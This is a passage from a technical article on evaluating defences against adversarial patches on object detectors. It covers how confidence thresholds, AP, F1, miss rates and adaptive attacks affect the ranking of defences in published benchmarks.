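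Dollár and colleagues summarised the curve with the log-average miss rate, which uses nine values of FPPI spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. At each value, the evaluator finds the lowest threshold that stays within the permitted number of false boxes and notes the miss rate. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) gives the formula for combining the nine miss rates, m₁ to m₉:

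log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine values of false positives per image (FPPI), evenly spaced on a log scale from 0.01 to 1. Halving any one of these miss rates lowers the mean by about 7 per cent, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Dollár and colleagues found the measure similar to the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI but more stable.

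The eight-box list comes from a single image, so its FPPI can only be a whole number. At the first eight FPPI values the detector can't draw any false boxes, which leaves two correct boxes and a miss rate of 0.6. At the ninth it can draw one, and the miss rate falls to 0.4. The log-average miss rate is 0.574. AP gives credit for the correct box at 0.40, but the log-average miss rate doesn't, because reaching that box would mean accepting two false boxes per image.

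*Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) also uses the log-average miss rate to study robustness, defining a detector's accuracy as 1 minus this rate. But if the evaluator recomputes the rate on attacked images, the nine thresholds move with the scores, so a uniform fall in confidence again has no effect. One remedy is to report miss rates at fixed confidence thresholds, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does for pedestrians at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. However, using the same thresholds for every detector brings back the problem of comparing scores on different scales.

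The log-average also treats all false boxes alike and all misses alike. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that several boxes on one pedestrian disturb an automated car less than "ghost detections" scattered around the scene, and they propose counting these separately. They also compute separate miss rates for clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres of the car, a limit based on the braking distance at 30 km/h. A defence that recovers distant pedestrians but not the one in front of the car could score well on the ordinary log-average.

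### Five changes to the same list

The table compares the measures on the eight-box list, starting with correct boxes that fit perfectly. The fixed threshold is 0.36, one of the values that give the best F1 on the original list. The changes, made one at a time, are:

- Every score halves.
- The correct box at 0.90 and the false box at 0.20 swap scores.
- The detector adds two false boxes at 0.85, above two of the correct boxes.
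- The detector adds two false boxes at 0.38, below all the correct boxes.
- Every correct box has an IoU of 0.72 instead of 1.

Higher is better for F1 and AP, and lower is better for LRP and the miss rate. If a value equals the one in the "Original" column, the measure does not detect the change.

| Measure | Original | Scores halved | Ranking scrambled | False boxes at 0.85 | False boxes at 0.38 | Loose boxes |
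|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at 0.36 | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.727 |
| Best F1 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| AP at IoU 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| AP averaged over IoU 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.342 |
| LRP at 0.36 | 0.429 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.749 |
| Optimal LRP | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.429 | 0.749 |
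| Log-average miss rate | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.574 |

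## Thresholds in published defence evaluations

Evaluations of defences often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim, such as hiding a person or making the detector detect an object that isn't there. Unlike AP, this rate requires a confidence threshold, because the evaluator has to decide which boxes count as detections.

### Attack success above 0.30

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,011 photographs, taken by 20 volunteers in public places, of 60 printed patches. Each patch is meant to make a detector report a particular object, such as an apple or a suitcase. An attack counts as successful if the detector draws a box that has a confidence score above 0.30, has an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch and is no more than twice the patch's size. The attack is a targeted success if the box also has the intended label.

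Braunegg and colleagues chose 0.30 because it is the standard threshold for the models in TensorFlow's public collection of trained detectors. At that threshold, the patches produced a false box of some class in 38 per cent of the photographs with Faster R-CNN, 31 per cent with RetinaNet and 17 per cent with SSD.

SSD therefore looks the hardest to fool, but this may be because its boxes score lower. The best thresholds that Oksuz and colleagues found on COCO were generally lower for SSD than for Faster R-CNN. If the APRICOT detectors differ in the same way, a threshold of 0.30 is stricter for SSD's false boxes than for Faster R-CNN's. Raising the threshold wouldn't selectively remove the false boxes on patches, because their scores had much the same spread as those of the detectors' other boxes.

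*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) used the same criteria to test SAC, the masking defence that also appears in the DisPatch tests. SAC reduced the targeted success rate against a Faster R-CNN from 7.97 to 2.17 per cent. The test used APRICOT's 138 development photographs, so this is a drop from 11 photographs to 3, and the full set shows only six different patches. The rates also don't distinguish a false box that disappeared from one whose score fell to 0.29.

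An attack success rate of this kind favours any defence that lowers confidence scores. If a defence halved every score, false boxes between 0.30 and 0.60 would fall below 0.30 and no longer count, although the detector would be no better at telling objects from patches. For hiding attacks, the rate favours defences that raise scores. Counting missed objects would expose defences that lower scores, but APRICOT has no annotations of the real objects in its photographs, so evaluators can't compute recall or F1 for those objects.

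### AP beside errors at one threshold

In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) reported mAP as well as errors at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Their defence blacks out regions with suspiciously fine texture or many saturated colours, and changes unusual colours to the nearest common ones. They tested it with a Faster R-CNN on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. In the table, a false box is one that scores above 0.5 and overlaps no real object. The last two attacks listed were adapted to the defence.

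| Detector and images | mAP (%) | Objects found (%) | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 44.67 | 52.74 | 0.81 |
| Undefended, attacked | 19.33 | 51.64 | 7.2 |
| Defended, same kind of attack | 44.33 | 53.39 | 0.89 |
| Defended, greyscale attack | 38.00 | 52.74 | 3.3 |
| Defended, attack with restricted colours | 43.33 | 52.71 | 1.3 |

The attack on the undefended detector hid almost no objects at this threshold, but it added more than six false boxes per image. Reporting only the share of objects found would have made the attack look harmless and the defence pointless. The large fall in mAP implies that many false boxes scored higher than correct ones, so a threshold high enough to remove them would also have removed correct boxes.

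Similar measures appear in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, a set of reference results from a software testbed for attacks and defences. The page doesn't state the confidence threshold. Feng, Jha and Prakash, who took their data and model from Armory, used 0.5 for the same measures, so the baselines may use that threshold too.

In one test, the detector with the higher mAP made more errors at the threshold. The test used 20 simulated overhead views, and the defence was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Under an attack called Robust DPatch, the undefended detector had a higher mAP than the defended one, 0.43 against 0.40, and found more objects, 57 per cent against 45. But it drew 16.9 false boxes per image, compared with 9.0 for the defended detector.

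Whether the defended or undefended detector has the higher F1 depends on the number of objects per image, which the page doesn't give. If duplicate boxes are ignored, the defended detector would have the higher F1 with fewer than about 20 objects per image. With 10 objects, F1 would be 0.38 with the defence and 0.35 without it. With 30, it would be 0.51 with the defence and 0.53 without it. The F1 ranking could therefore be the opposite of the mAP ranking, although 20 images are too few to settle such small differences.

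Even on clean images, the defended detector found 54 per cent of the objects and drew 1.7 false boxes per image, compared with 68 per cent and 3.1 for the undefended one. Its mAP was also lower (0.59 against 0.65), so it probably ranked boxes less well, but lower confidence scores may explain part of the difference in objects found. If so, choosing a separate threshold for each detector on clean images would recover some of the lost objects.

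The results of another Armory test, on 31 street-level images with depth measurements, look more like a simple shift in confidence. On clean images, mAP was almost the same with the defence (0.86) as without it (0.87). But the defended detector found slightly more objects (91 per cent against 88) and produced about twice as many false boxes (2.55 per image against 1.23). Higher scores on all boxes would have this effect at a fixed threshold. The comparison under attack is then between the undefended detector and one that reports objects more readily.

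### F1 for flagging an attack

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses F1 to measure how well a defence recognises attacked images. A true positive is an attacked image that raises an alert, a false positive is a clean image that raises one, and a false negative is an attacked image that doesn't. The calculation doesn't count the objects that the detector finds, so a high F1 in a paper on defences does not necessarily mean that the detector finds objects well.

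The defence adds small images to the input and runs the detector again. One type, the canary, is a picture of an object that would be unusual in the scene, such as a zebra. Training makes it easy to detect in clean images and hard to detect near an adversarial patch, so a missing zebra raises an alert. The other type, the woodpecker, counteracts the patch. The defence also raises an alert if a person appears in the output who wasn't there before.

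To decide where to place these images, the defence looks for boxes that an attack may have suppressed. In YOLOv8, for example, these are boxes that score below the detector's reporting threshold of 0.25 but above a second threshold of 0.05. The defence can work only because a hiding attack usually leaves a low-scoring box on the person, as in the halved-scores example.

The developers chose the second threshold on validation images, half of them attacked. They scored each candidate value on how well the defence marked attacked people, left other people unmarked and placed the boxes. For YOLOv2, values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075 scored 280, 285 and 277 points, so the choice among them made little difference. The developers also chose the size of the added images that gave the highest F1 on the validation set.

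These choices depended on examples of an attack, but not on the test images. The test also included attack methods that the developers had not used for training or tuning. With canary and woodpecker together, F1 was 0.961 for known attacks and 0.947 for unknown ones, so tuning to a known attack gave little advantage here. The F1 of SAC, which the developers retrained on the known methods, fell from 0.828 for known attacks to 0.037 for unknown ones.

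Flagging also involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms, and the compared defences balanced the two very differently. Over the whole test, ObjectSeeker had an F1 of 0.807, compared with 0.749 for the Universal Defensive Frame (UDF), which adds a trained border around the image. But ObjectSeeker raised false alarms on 28.2 per cent of clean images, and UDF on 5.3 per cent.

ObjectSeeker's lead over UDF depends on how common attacks are. The test had 8,760 attacked images and 6,071 clean ones, so 59 per cent were attacked. The F1 scores and false-alarm rates imply that ObjectSeeker flagged roughly 81 per cent of the attacked images and UDF roughly 62 per cent. If only a tenth of the images were attacked and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, F1 would be about 0.37 for ObjectSeeker and 0.59 for UDF, which would put UDF ahead. Attacked images are presumably much rarer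 than that for most cameras.

APRICOT scores its flagging methods separately from attack success, but a detection threshold still affects some of the flagging results. Two of the methods look for suspicious boxes among the 4,428 that scored above 0.3, and patches caused 273 of those 4,428. A different threshold would change both numbers and therefore the difficulty of the task.

### A benchmark of eleven defences

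*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025) is a much larger comparison. It covers 11 defences, 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors, with 94 patches on 94,000 images. Its main measure is AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The paper also reports attack success rates, but its main text doesn't state the confidence threshold used to calculate them.

In the main comparison, which covers nine of the defences under hiding attacks, average AP was 30.7 per cent without a defence. The highest averages were 76.5 for NutNet, 76.1 for PAD and 75.9 for NAPGuard. Their lowest AP for any combination of detector and patch varied more, at 55.8 for NutNet, 46.9 for NAPGuard and 41.0 for PAD, so ranking by worst case puts NAPGuard ahead of PAD.

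The average also does not show how much results differed between detectors. NutNet was the best defence overall, but on YOLOv7, one of the eleven detectors, its AP was 63.7 per cent, slightly lower than the 65.1 per cent without any defence. NAPGuard had the highest AP on YOLOv7, at 77.7 per cent.

Some earlier evaluations had judged defences by how accurately they locate the patch. The benchmark measured this accuracy as the overlap between the defence's mask and the true patch. The overlap was a poor guide to how well a defence stopped attacks. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, had the lowest attack success rate.

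The results for one attack, T-SEA, show that overlap can be a poor guide to AP. PAD, Ad-YOLO and SAC had nearly the same overlap, between 21 and 24 per cent, but their AP was 73.6, 56.3 and 48.8 respectively. NutNet had a lower overlap, 18 per cent, and an AP of 68.0.

Overlap scores do not distinguish between masking too much and masking too little. PAD often masks background along with the patch, which lowers its overlap but still removes the patch. SAC tends to draw smaller masks, and the attack may still work if part of the patch stays visible. Masking too much can also be harmful. In tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and covered them, and several defences that had done worse than PAD on digital images outperformed it.

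AP reflects what a user wants from a defence better than mask overlap does, but it can stay high even when the detector's confidence in real objects falls sharply, as in the ARMOR tests.

### Adaptive attacks

The ranking of defences can change more when the attacker knows the defence than when the measure changes. Liu and colleagues compared SAC with four other defences on COCO in their tests on digital images. The table gives mAP with a 100 by 100 pixel patch, first when the attacker ignores the defence and then when the attacker accounts for it.

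| Defence | Clean | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Retraining on attacked images | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing (LGS) | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Retraining moves from last to second among the defences, because an ordinary attack on a retrained detector already targets the whole defended system. The three defences that smooth or compress the image lose nearly all their advantage. Because mAP uses no single threshold, the evaluator's choice of threshold cannot explain these changes.

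SAC's performance drops little in this table, but the 2025 benchmark found that adaptive attacks easily bypass it. The two studies used different adaptive attacks, and a defence can appear robust only because the attack was weak. Liu and colleagues tested their own defence against the strongest adaptive attack they had found, which gives an upper limit on its robustness to such attacks.

Among the benchmark's other defences, PAD held up well. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, although DIFFender's average AP under ordinary attacks was the lowest of the nine. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attributes PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which is hard to optimise an attack against, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its image generator. A better attack might still defeat either defence. Zmask and Jedi were also fairly resistant, because they look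 for features that patches need to work, so an attacker who suppresses those features also weakens the patch.

### One sweep across thresholds

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured attack success at several thresholds, though on undefended detectors. They made a separate patch for each detector, with full access to that detector, and digitally placed it on the middle of the person in 331 single-person validation images.

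A patch can hide a person from a detector simply by covering part of the body. To exclude this effect, Liang and colleagues first put a plain grey square in the patch's place and kept only the images in which the detector still found the person. Their measure, the conditional attack success rate, is the share of these images in which the detector misses the person once the adversarial patch replaces the grey square. A person counts as found if any reported box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one.

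The main results use a threshold of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that take a text prompt. The sweep of the three text-prompt detectors gave the following success rates, in per cent, where a lower rate means a more robust detector.

| Threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
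| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

YOLO-World is the least robust of the three models at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and the most robust from 0.2 upwards. The other two, both labelled GDINO, are versions of Grounding DINO. GDINO-Tiny still draws a correct box around most of the people it misses at a threshold of 0.3, but with a score between 0.1 and 0.3.

The thresholds also affect comparisons between the two groups. RT-DETRv2, which has a fixed list of classes, had a success rate of 61.9 per cent at its usual threshold of 0.5, almost the same as GDINO-Tiny at 0.3. With both at 0.1, the rates were 34.7 per cent for RT-DETRv2 and 4.5 per cent for GDINO-Tiny.

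The set of images counted appears to change with the threshold. It is defined as the images in which the detector finds the person behind the grey square, and a detector finds fewer people at a higher threshold. Liang and colleagues don't give the size of the set at each threshold, but no single size between 200 and 331 produces all four of YOLO-World's percentages.

The success rate can rise just because the set shrinks. If a patch hides 150 people at both a low and a high threshold, but the number of people found behind the grey square falls from 300 to 200, the rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent. This can't explain most of GDINO-Tiny's rise from 4.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.1 to 63.6 per cent at 0.3. The 4.5 per cent amounts to at most 15 images. For 15 images to make up 63.6 per cent of the set at 0.3, the set would have to contain only about 24, but GDINO-Tiny found the person in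 more than 97 per cent of the images without a patch.

The measure also ignores false boxes. Lowering the threshold can only help the detector find the person, so the lowest threshold always looks best. The sweep doesn't show how many false boxes GDINO-Tiny draws at 0.1. If the best thresholds from the cowpea tests (0.30 for Grounding DINO and 0.24 for YOLO-World) also suited people, YOLO-World would be much more robust in use than GDINO-Tiny.

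### Evidence on defence rankings

The evaluations differ both in what they measure and in whether the measure depends on a threshold.

| Evaluation | Measure | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Braunegg and colleagues | False boxes on patches | 0.30 |
| Liu and colleagues, digital images | mAP | None |
| Liu and colleagues, APRICOT photographs | False boxes with the attacker's intended label | 0.30 |
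| Feng, Jha and Prakash | mAP, objects found or missed, false boxes | None for mAP, 0.5 for the rest |
| Armory | The same measures | None for mAP, not stated for the rest |
| *Fight Fire with Fire* | F1 for flagging attacked images | 0.05 or 0.075 to find suppressed boxes |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* | AP for people, attack success | None for AP, not stated in the main text for attack success |
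| Liang and colleagues | People hidden by a patch | 0.5 or 0.3, with a sweep from 0.1 to 0.7 |

The evaluations that state a threshold for counting the detector's boxes use a conventional value such as 0.30 or 0.5, not one chosen for each defence on clean images. None of these results rank several defences at more than one threshold, so there is little direct evidence that the threshold reverses rankings of defences. The sweep by Liang and colleagues comes closest, but it compares undefended detectors. In the 2025 benchmark, NutNet ranks first by both average AP and attack success, so at least the winner there is the same with and without a threshold.

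## How to compare defences fairly

In a fair comparison, each defence runs at a threshold that an operator could have chosen before the attack. The evaluator picks that threshold using clean images, keeps it fixed while attacking the defended detector, and counts the errors. AP and curves over many thresholds can then help explain why a defence did well or badly.

### Setting the threshold before the attack

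The evaluator needs to choose thresholds on validation images and measure results on separate test images, because tuning a threshold on the test images inflates F1. A random split isn't enough for video frames, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and near-copies of the validation images end up in the test set. To avoid this with frames from drone videos, *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) grouped the frames by a shared part of the file name and kept each group on one side of the split.

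AegisBench tests detectors that look for missing people in aerial photographs. The photographs have simulated smoke, glare, rain or darkness instead of an attack, but the benchmark's way of handling thresholds also suits defences. For each detector and each of two image collections, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold with the highest F1 on clean validation images.

| Detector | Threshold on HERIDAL | Threshold on SARD |
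|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| RT-DETR | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The thresholds are so far apart that a shared value of 0.5 would have given Faster R-CNN a very different balance of missed objects and false boxes from the one that suits it.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani then kept each threshold fixed across the clean test images and nine kinds of damage at three levels of severity. They didn't re-tune the thresholds, since a search team commits to one before a mission. Re-tuning could also make a detector look robust only because its threshold had changed more than another's.

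A defence that retrains the detector needs a new threshold, chosen by the same rule as the original. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained Faster R-CNN with darkened SARD images, its best threshold on clean images fell from 0.96 to 0.65. Keeping 0.96 would have put the retrained detector at a disadvantage even on those images. The evaluator should therefore freeze the threshold only after the defence is in place.

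The same discipline applies to a defence's other settings. *ObjectSeeker*, the certified defence that runs a detector on masked copies of the image, has a setting for the number of masks and another for how readily it merges boxes. Both were set to values that lowered AP on clean validation images by only about 1 percentage point, and repeating the selection on other random validation sets gave the same values.

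### Matched clean recall

Choosing the threshold with the highest clean F1 is a convenient default because it requires no knowledge of the application, but it leaves the defences at different balances of misses and false boxes. In the invented comparison, A runs at a threshold of 0.6 and draws 6 false boxes on clean images, while B runs at 0.4 and draws 14.

Another rule is to set each defence's threshold so that all of them find the same share of objects in clean images. Xiang and Mittal (2021) did this for DetectorGuard, a defence that combines an ordinary detector with a second model. The second model estimates where the objects are, using methods that limit how much a patch can affect it. If it finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert.

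DetectorGuard certifies an object if it finds the object on the clean image and will provably either detect part of it or raise an alert under every patch attack within stated limits. Certified recall is the share of real objects that are certified. A developer could raise it just by lowering the confidence threshold, because the detector would then find more objects on the clean image.

To prevent this, Xiang and Mittal report certified recall at a fixed clean recall, 0.8 on Pascal images and 0.6 on the harder COCO images. The ObjectSeeker paper compares its defence with DetectorGuard at the same levels, using the YOLOR detector for both and a patch that covers 1 per cent of the image. It also includes a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores class labels, because DetectorGuard guarantees only that something is there.

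| Images and patch position | Certified recall, ObjectSeeker without labels (%) | Certified recall, DetectorGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal, far from the object | 61.9 | 32.7 |
| Pascal, over the object | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| COCO, far from the object | 44.6 | 13.7 |
| COCO, over the object | 18.1 | 3.0 |

Because clean recall is equal, ObjectSeeker's lead can't come from a detector that finds more objects to begin with. The developers chose 0.8 for Pascal because precision on clean images starts to fall quickly above that level. They also plotted certified recall against clean recall, so readers can check other levels. (The lead does depend on computing time. With less than about 20 times the running time of an undefended detector, DetectorGuard certifies more objects.)

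Defences with the same clean recall can still produce different numbers of false boxes. ObjectSeeker has one confidence threshold for the original image and another for the masked copies. *ObjectSeeker* shows that lowering the second threshold raises certified recall but reduces precision on clean images. A developer could lower it to gain certified recall, then adjust the first threshold to keep clean recall at 0.8. An evaluator who matches recall should therefore report clean precision too.

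A fair comparison also counts false alerts. At the matched recall, DetectorGuard raised an alert on 5.2 per cent of the clean Pascal images, while ObjectSeeker never raises alerts. When Xiang and Mittal calculate precision and recall, they treat an image with a false alert as one where the detector drew no boxes and missed every object. This makes the results on clean images comparable between a defence that raises alerts and one that doesn't.

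The number of false boxes at a given recall can also vary widely. With misses kept within 20 per cent, the road-scene detector that Taylor and colleagues tested produced between 1.6 and 117 false boxes per image, depending on the weather and light.

### A budget for false boxes

An operator who knows how many false alarms the staff can handle can start from that number instead. The evaluator sets a limit on false boxes in clean validation images and gives each defence the lowest threshold that stays within that limit, since lowering a threshold never reduces recall.

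The table applies this rule to A and B, again assuming that the validation images give the same counts as the clean test images. There are 100 objects, and recall is measured on the attacked images.

| False boxes allowed on clean images | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Attacked recall of A | Attacked recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 14 to 21 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
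| 22 to 49 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50 to 59 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 60 or more | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The ranking of A and B still reverses, but it now depends on how many false boxes the operator can tolerate. An operator who can tolerate 25 should choose B, which finds 66 of the attacked objects, against 58 for A. An operator who can tolerate 60 should choose A, which finds 76, against 72 for B.

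A's recall jumps between 59 and 60 false boxes because there are only three thresholds. A real evaluation should use every score in the validation set as a possible threshold, so that a budget of 59 gives nearly the same result as a budget of 60.

Changing the clean recall at which the defences are matched reverses the comparison in the same way. If each defence uses the highest threshold at which it still finds at least 86 of the 100 objects on clean images, both run at 0.4 and B does better under attack. If they must find at least 90, both run at 0.2 and A does better.

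The budget applies only to clean images, so it doesn't limit false boxes during an attack. With both thresholds at 0.2, A draws 24 false boxes on the attacked images and B draws 40. An evaluator should report these counts next to recall, particularly for attacks that aim to create false boxes.

For published comparisons, a budget per image is the better choice when the intended use suggests one. Matched clean recall suits tests of hiding attacks, as long as the comparison also reports clean precision. When the use is unknown, the threshold with the highest clean F1 is a reasonable default, but readers with a particular use in mind will also need results at other thresholds.

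### Attacking the defence at its threshold

Once the threshold is fixed, the attack should target the whole defended system, including the threshold. A hiding attack succeeds when every box that matches the object scores below the threshold. Suppose an evaluator generates patches with a program that stops once those scores fall below 0.5, then tests the patches on a defence whose threshold is 0.3. A box that scores 0.4 still counts as a detection, so the defence looks robust, although the attack might have pushed the score below 0.3 if it had continued.

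The attack also has to account for any masking, restoration or filtering that the defence adds. The adaptive attacks that bypassed SAC in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* did this.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) shows how to compare defences fairly when an image classifier uses a confidence threshold. Its method trains the classifier to give attacked images low confidence. The classifier then rejects any prediction whose confidence is below the threshold.

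They chose the threshold using only clean images, so that at least 99 per cent of the correctly classified ones in a held-out set of 1,000 would pass. They let every method in the comparison reject images and set its threshold by the same rule. They did not use the usual summary over all thresholds because it includes thresholds at which the classifier would reject many correct predictions on clean images, which they considered unacceptable.

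An ordinary attack is weak against this defence because it reduces confidence in the correct class, which can leave a wrong prediction with low confidence that the classifier then rejects. Stutz and colleagues therefore wrote an attack that raises confidence in a wrong class, so that the wrong prediction passes the confidence threshold.

They used seven attacks and ran several of them from different starting points, for 84 runs in total. For each image, they kept the adversarial version with the highest confidence across all runs. The table shows the error rates, in per cent, on photographs of house numbers at the frozen thresholds; lower is better.

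| Training | Strongest single run | Worst case for each image over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 23.6 | 39.1 |

The new method is better in both columns, but its lead shrinks from 28.5 percentage points to 16.9. A single attack run was nearly as damaging as the worst case for standard training but much less damaging than the worst case for the new method, so an evaluator who used only one run would have overestimated the new method's advantage by 11.6 percentage points.

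When a detector is tested against several hiding attacks, the corresponding rule is to count an object as found only if the detector finds it under every attack. False boxes need a separate worst case, because the attack that hides the most objects may not create the most false boxes.

A certified defence's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the attack used to test it, because the proof covers every attacker within the stated limits. But the main results for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker assume a single patch of a given size. They also count an object as safe if the system detects even a tiny part of it, whereas ordinary recall usually requires an IoU of 0.5. Certified recall therefore shouldn't be ranked against recall under a tested attack.

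### Errors at the threshold

The basic results are the numbers of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects, with precision, recall and F1, on both clean and attacked images. The clean results show how much the defence worsens detection when nobody is attacking, which is nearly all the time for most systems.

AegisBench shows why recall alone isn't enough. Under the most severe glare, the recall of Faster R-CNN on SARD fell from 0.879 to 0.629, a moderate loss compared with other conditions. But false boxes on the same 862 images rose from 33 to 655, so someone watching the drone's video would have to check nearly twenty times as many false alarms. Precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, and F1, calculated from precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.57.

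AP helps to show whether recall at the frozen threshold is low because the detector gives correct boxes low scores or because it doesn't draw them at all. In the darkest AegisBench images, which have about a twentieth of the original light, all three detectors had a recall of exactly zero on both collections. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also checked mAP, which was at most 0.010. It would probably have been much higher if the detectors had still been drawing correct boxes with low scores, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

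The results for moderate rain on HERIDAL are different. At the frozen thresholds, YOLOv11 found 34.1 per cent of the people and RT-DETR 21.7 per cent, but RT-DETR had a slightly higher mAP, 0.497 against 0.474. AP can't be higher than the best recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so RT-DETR must have had correct boxes on about half the people or more. Its threshold of 0.65 discarded most of them. A search team that had set its threshold in fine weather would still have done better with YOLOv11.

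The evaluator should also report the best F1 under attack and label it as a maximum. Its gap from the frozen F1 (0.246 for A and 0 for B) shows how much of the loss comes from the threshold.

Recording the highest score of any box that matches each object, or 0 if no box matches, gives a more direct view. *ContextShift* (2026) used these scores to study objects placed in altered surroundings. The objects that the detectors still found kept nearly the same high confidence, while many others dropped to 0. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but most of the damage was to objects with no matching box. After a hiding attack, these scores would show whether a defence had left objects just below its threshold or lost them altogether.

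### Curves over thresholds

Readers who need a different operating point can use a curve to find the result there. Liang and colleagues give attack success rates at several thresholds for three detectors with a fixed list of classes. YOLO11s is the least robust at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.7, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is chosen. The measured order of YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 does change. At 0.5, the attack succeeds in hiding people 61.9 per cent of the time against RT-DETRv2 and 65.3 per cent against YOLO26s. At 0.7, the rates are 68.6 per cent for RT-DETRv2 and 67.9 per cent for YOLO26s, but that difference amounts to at most two or three people, so it isn't evidence of a real reversal.

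Defences may scale their scores differently, so it is better to plot attacked recall against the number of false boxes on clean images than against the raw threshold. Along any vertical line on this chart, the reader can then compare the recall of defences that cause the same number of false alarms in ordinary use. For A and B, the chart would show the same crossing as the table of budgets.

### Intervals and training runs

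A difference in F1 between two defences may be due to the particular test images. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The evaluator draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then computes the F1 of both defences on this sample and records the difference. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form a confidence interval.

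Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. If each F1 has a standard error of 0.035 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, their difference has a standard error of 0.027. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.049, and a real difference might go unnoticed.

Attacked versions of the same photograph aren't independent, so they should stay together when the data is resampled. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, tested a person detector on 85,800 images made from 1,650 photographs. They resampled the photographs and kept all 52 versions of each. Resampling individual images would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

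The bootstrap can't show the uncertainty when recall is exactly zero, because every resample also has a recall of zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. If the detector finds none of 1,097 people and the cases are independent, the true recall could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

Resampling the images doesn't show how much the results depend on chance during training. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times on SARD, changing only the random seed, and used clean images to choose a threshold for each run.

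| Training run | Threshold | Recall, clean | Recall, mildest darkness | 95% interval for mildest darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.157 to 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.874 | 0.200 | 0.170 to 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.234 | 0.207 to 0.265 |

The recall of the third run in mild darkness lies outside the interval for the first, although only the seed changed. So if a defence improves recall by 0.05 in a single training run, the improvement could be luck. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but they are much better than one. Defences that don't change the detector also need several runs if they train a model of their own, for example to find patches.

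### When the frozen threshold doesn't fit

One complaint about frozen thresholds is that they can exaggerate a failure, because a detector that scores every object just below its threshold gets zero recall, the same as one that has lost the objects completely. A developer can tell the two apart using AP or the best F1, but both detectors are equally bad for the operator, who sees no boxes either way.

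Freezing the threshold sometimes lowers F1 only slightly. Becker and colleagues damaged images with 17 effects, including noise, blur and fog. The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from about 0.28 on images similar to the clean ones down to about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. Yet a single threshold chosen on clean images gave an average F1 of 0.6407 over all conditions, and choosing the best threshold for each condition raised this only to 0.6620. Freezing could lower F1 more under an attack aimed at the scores, as it does for A.

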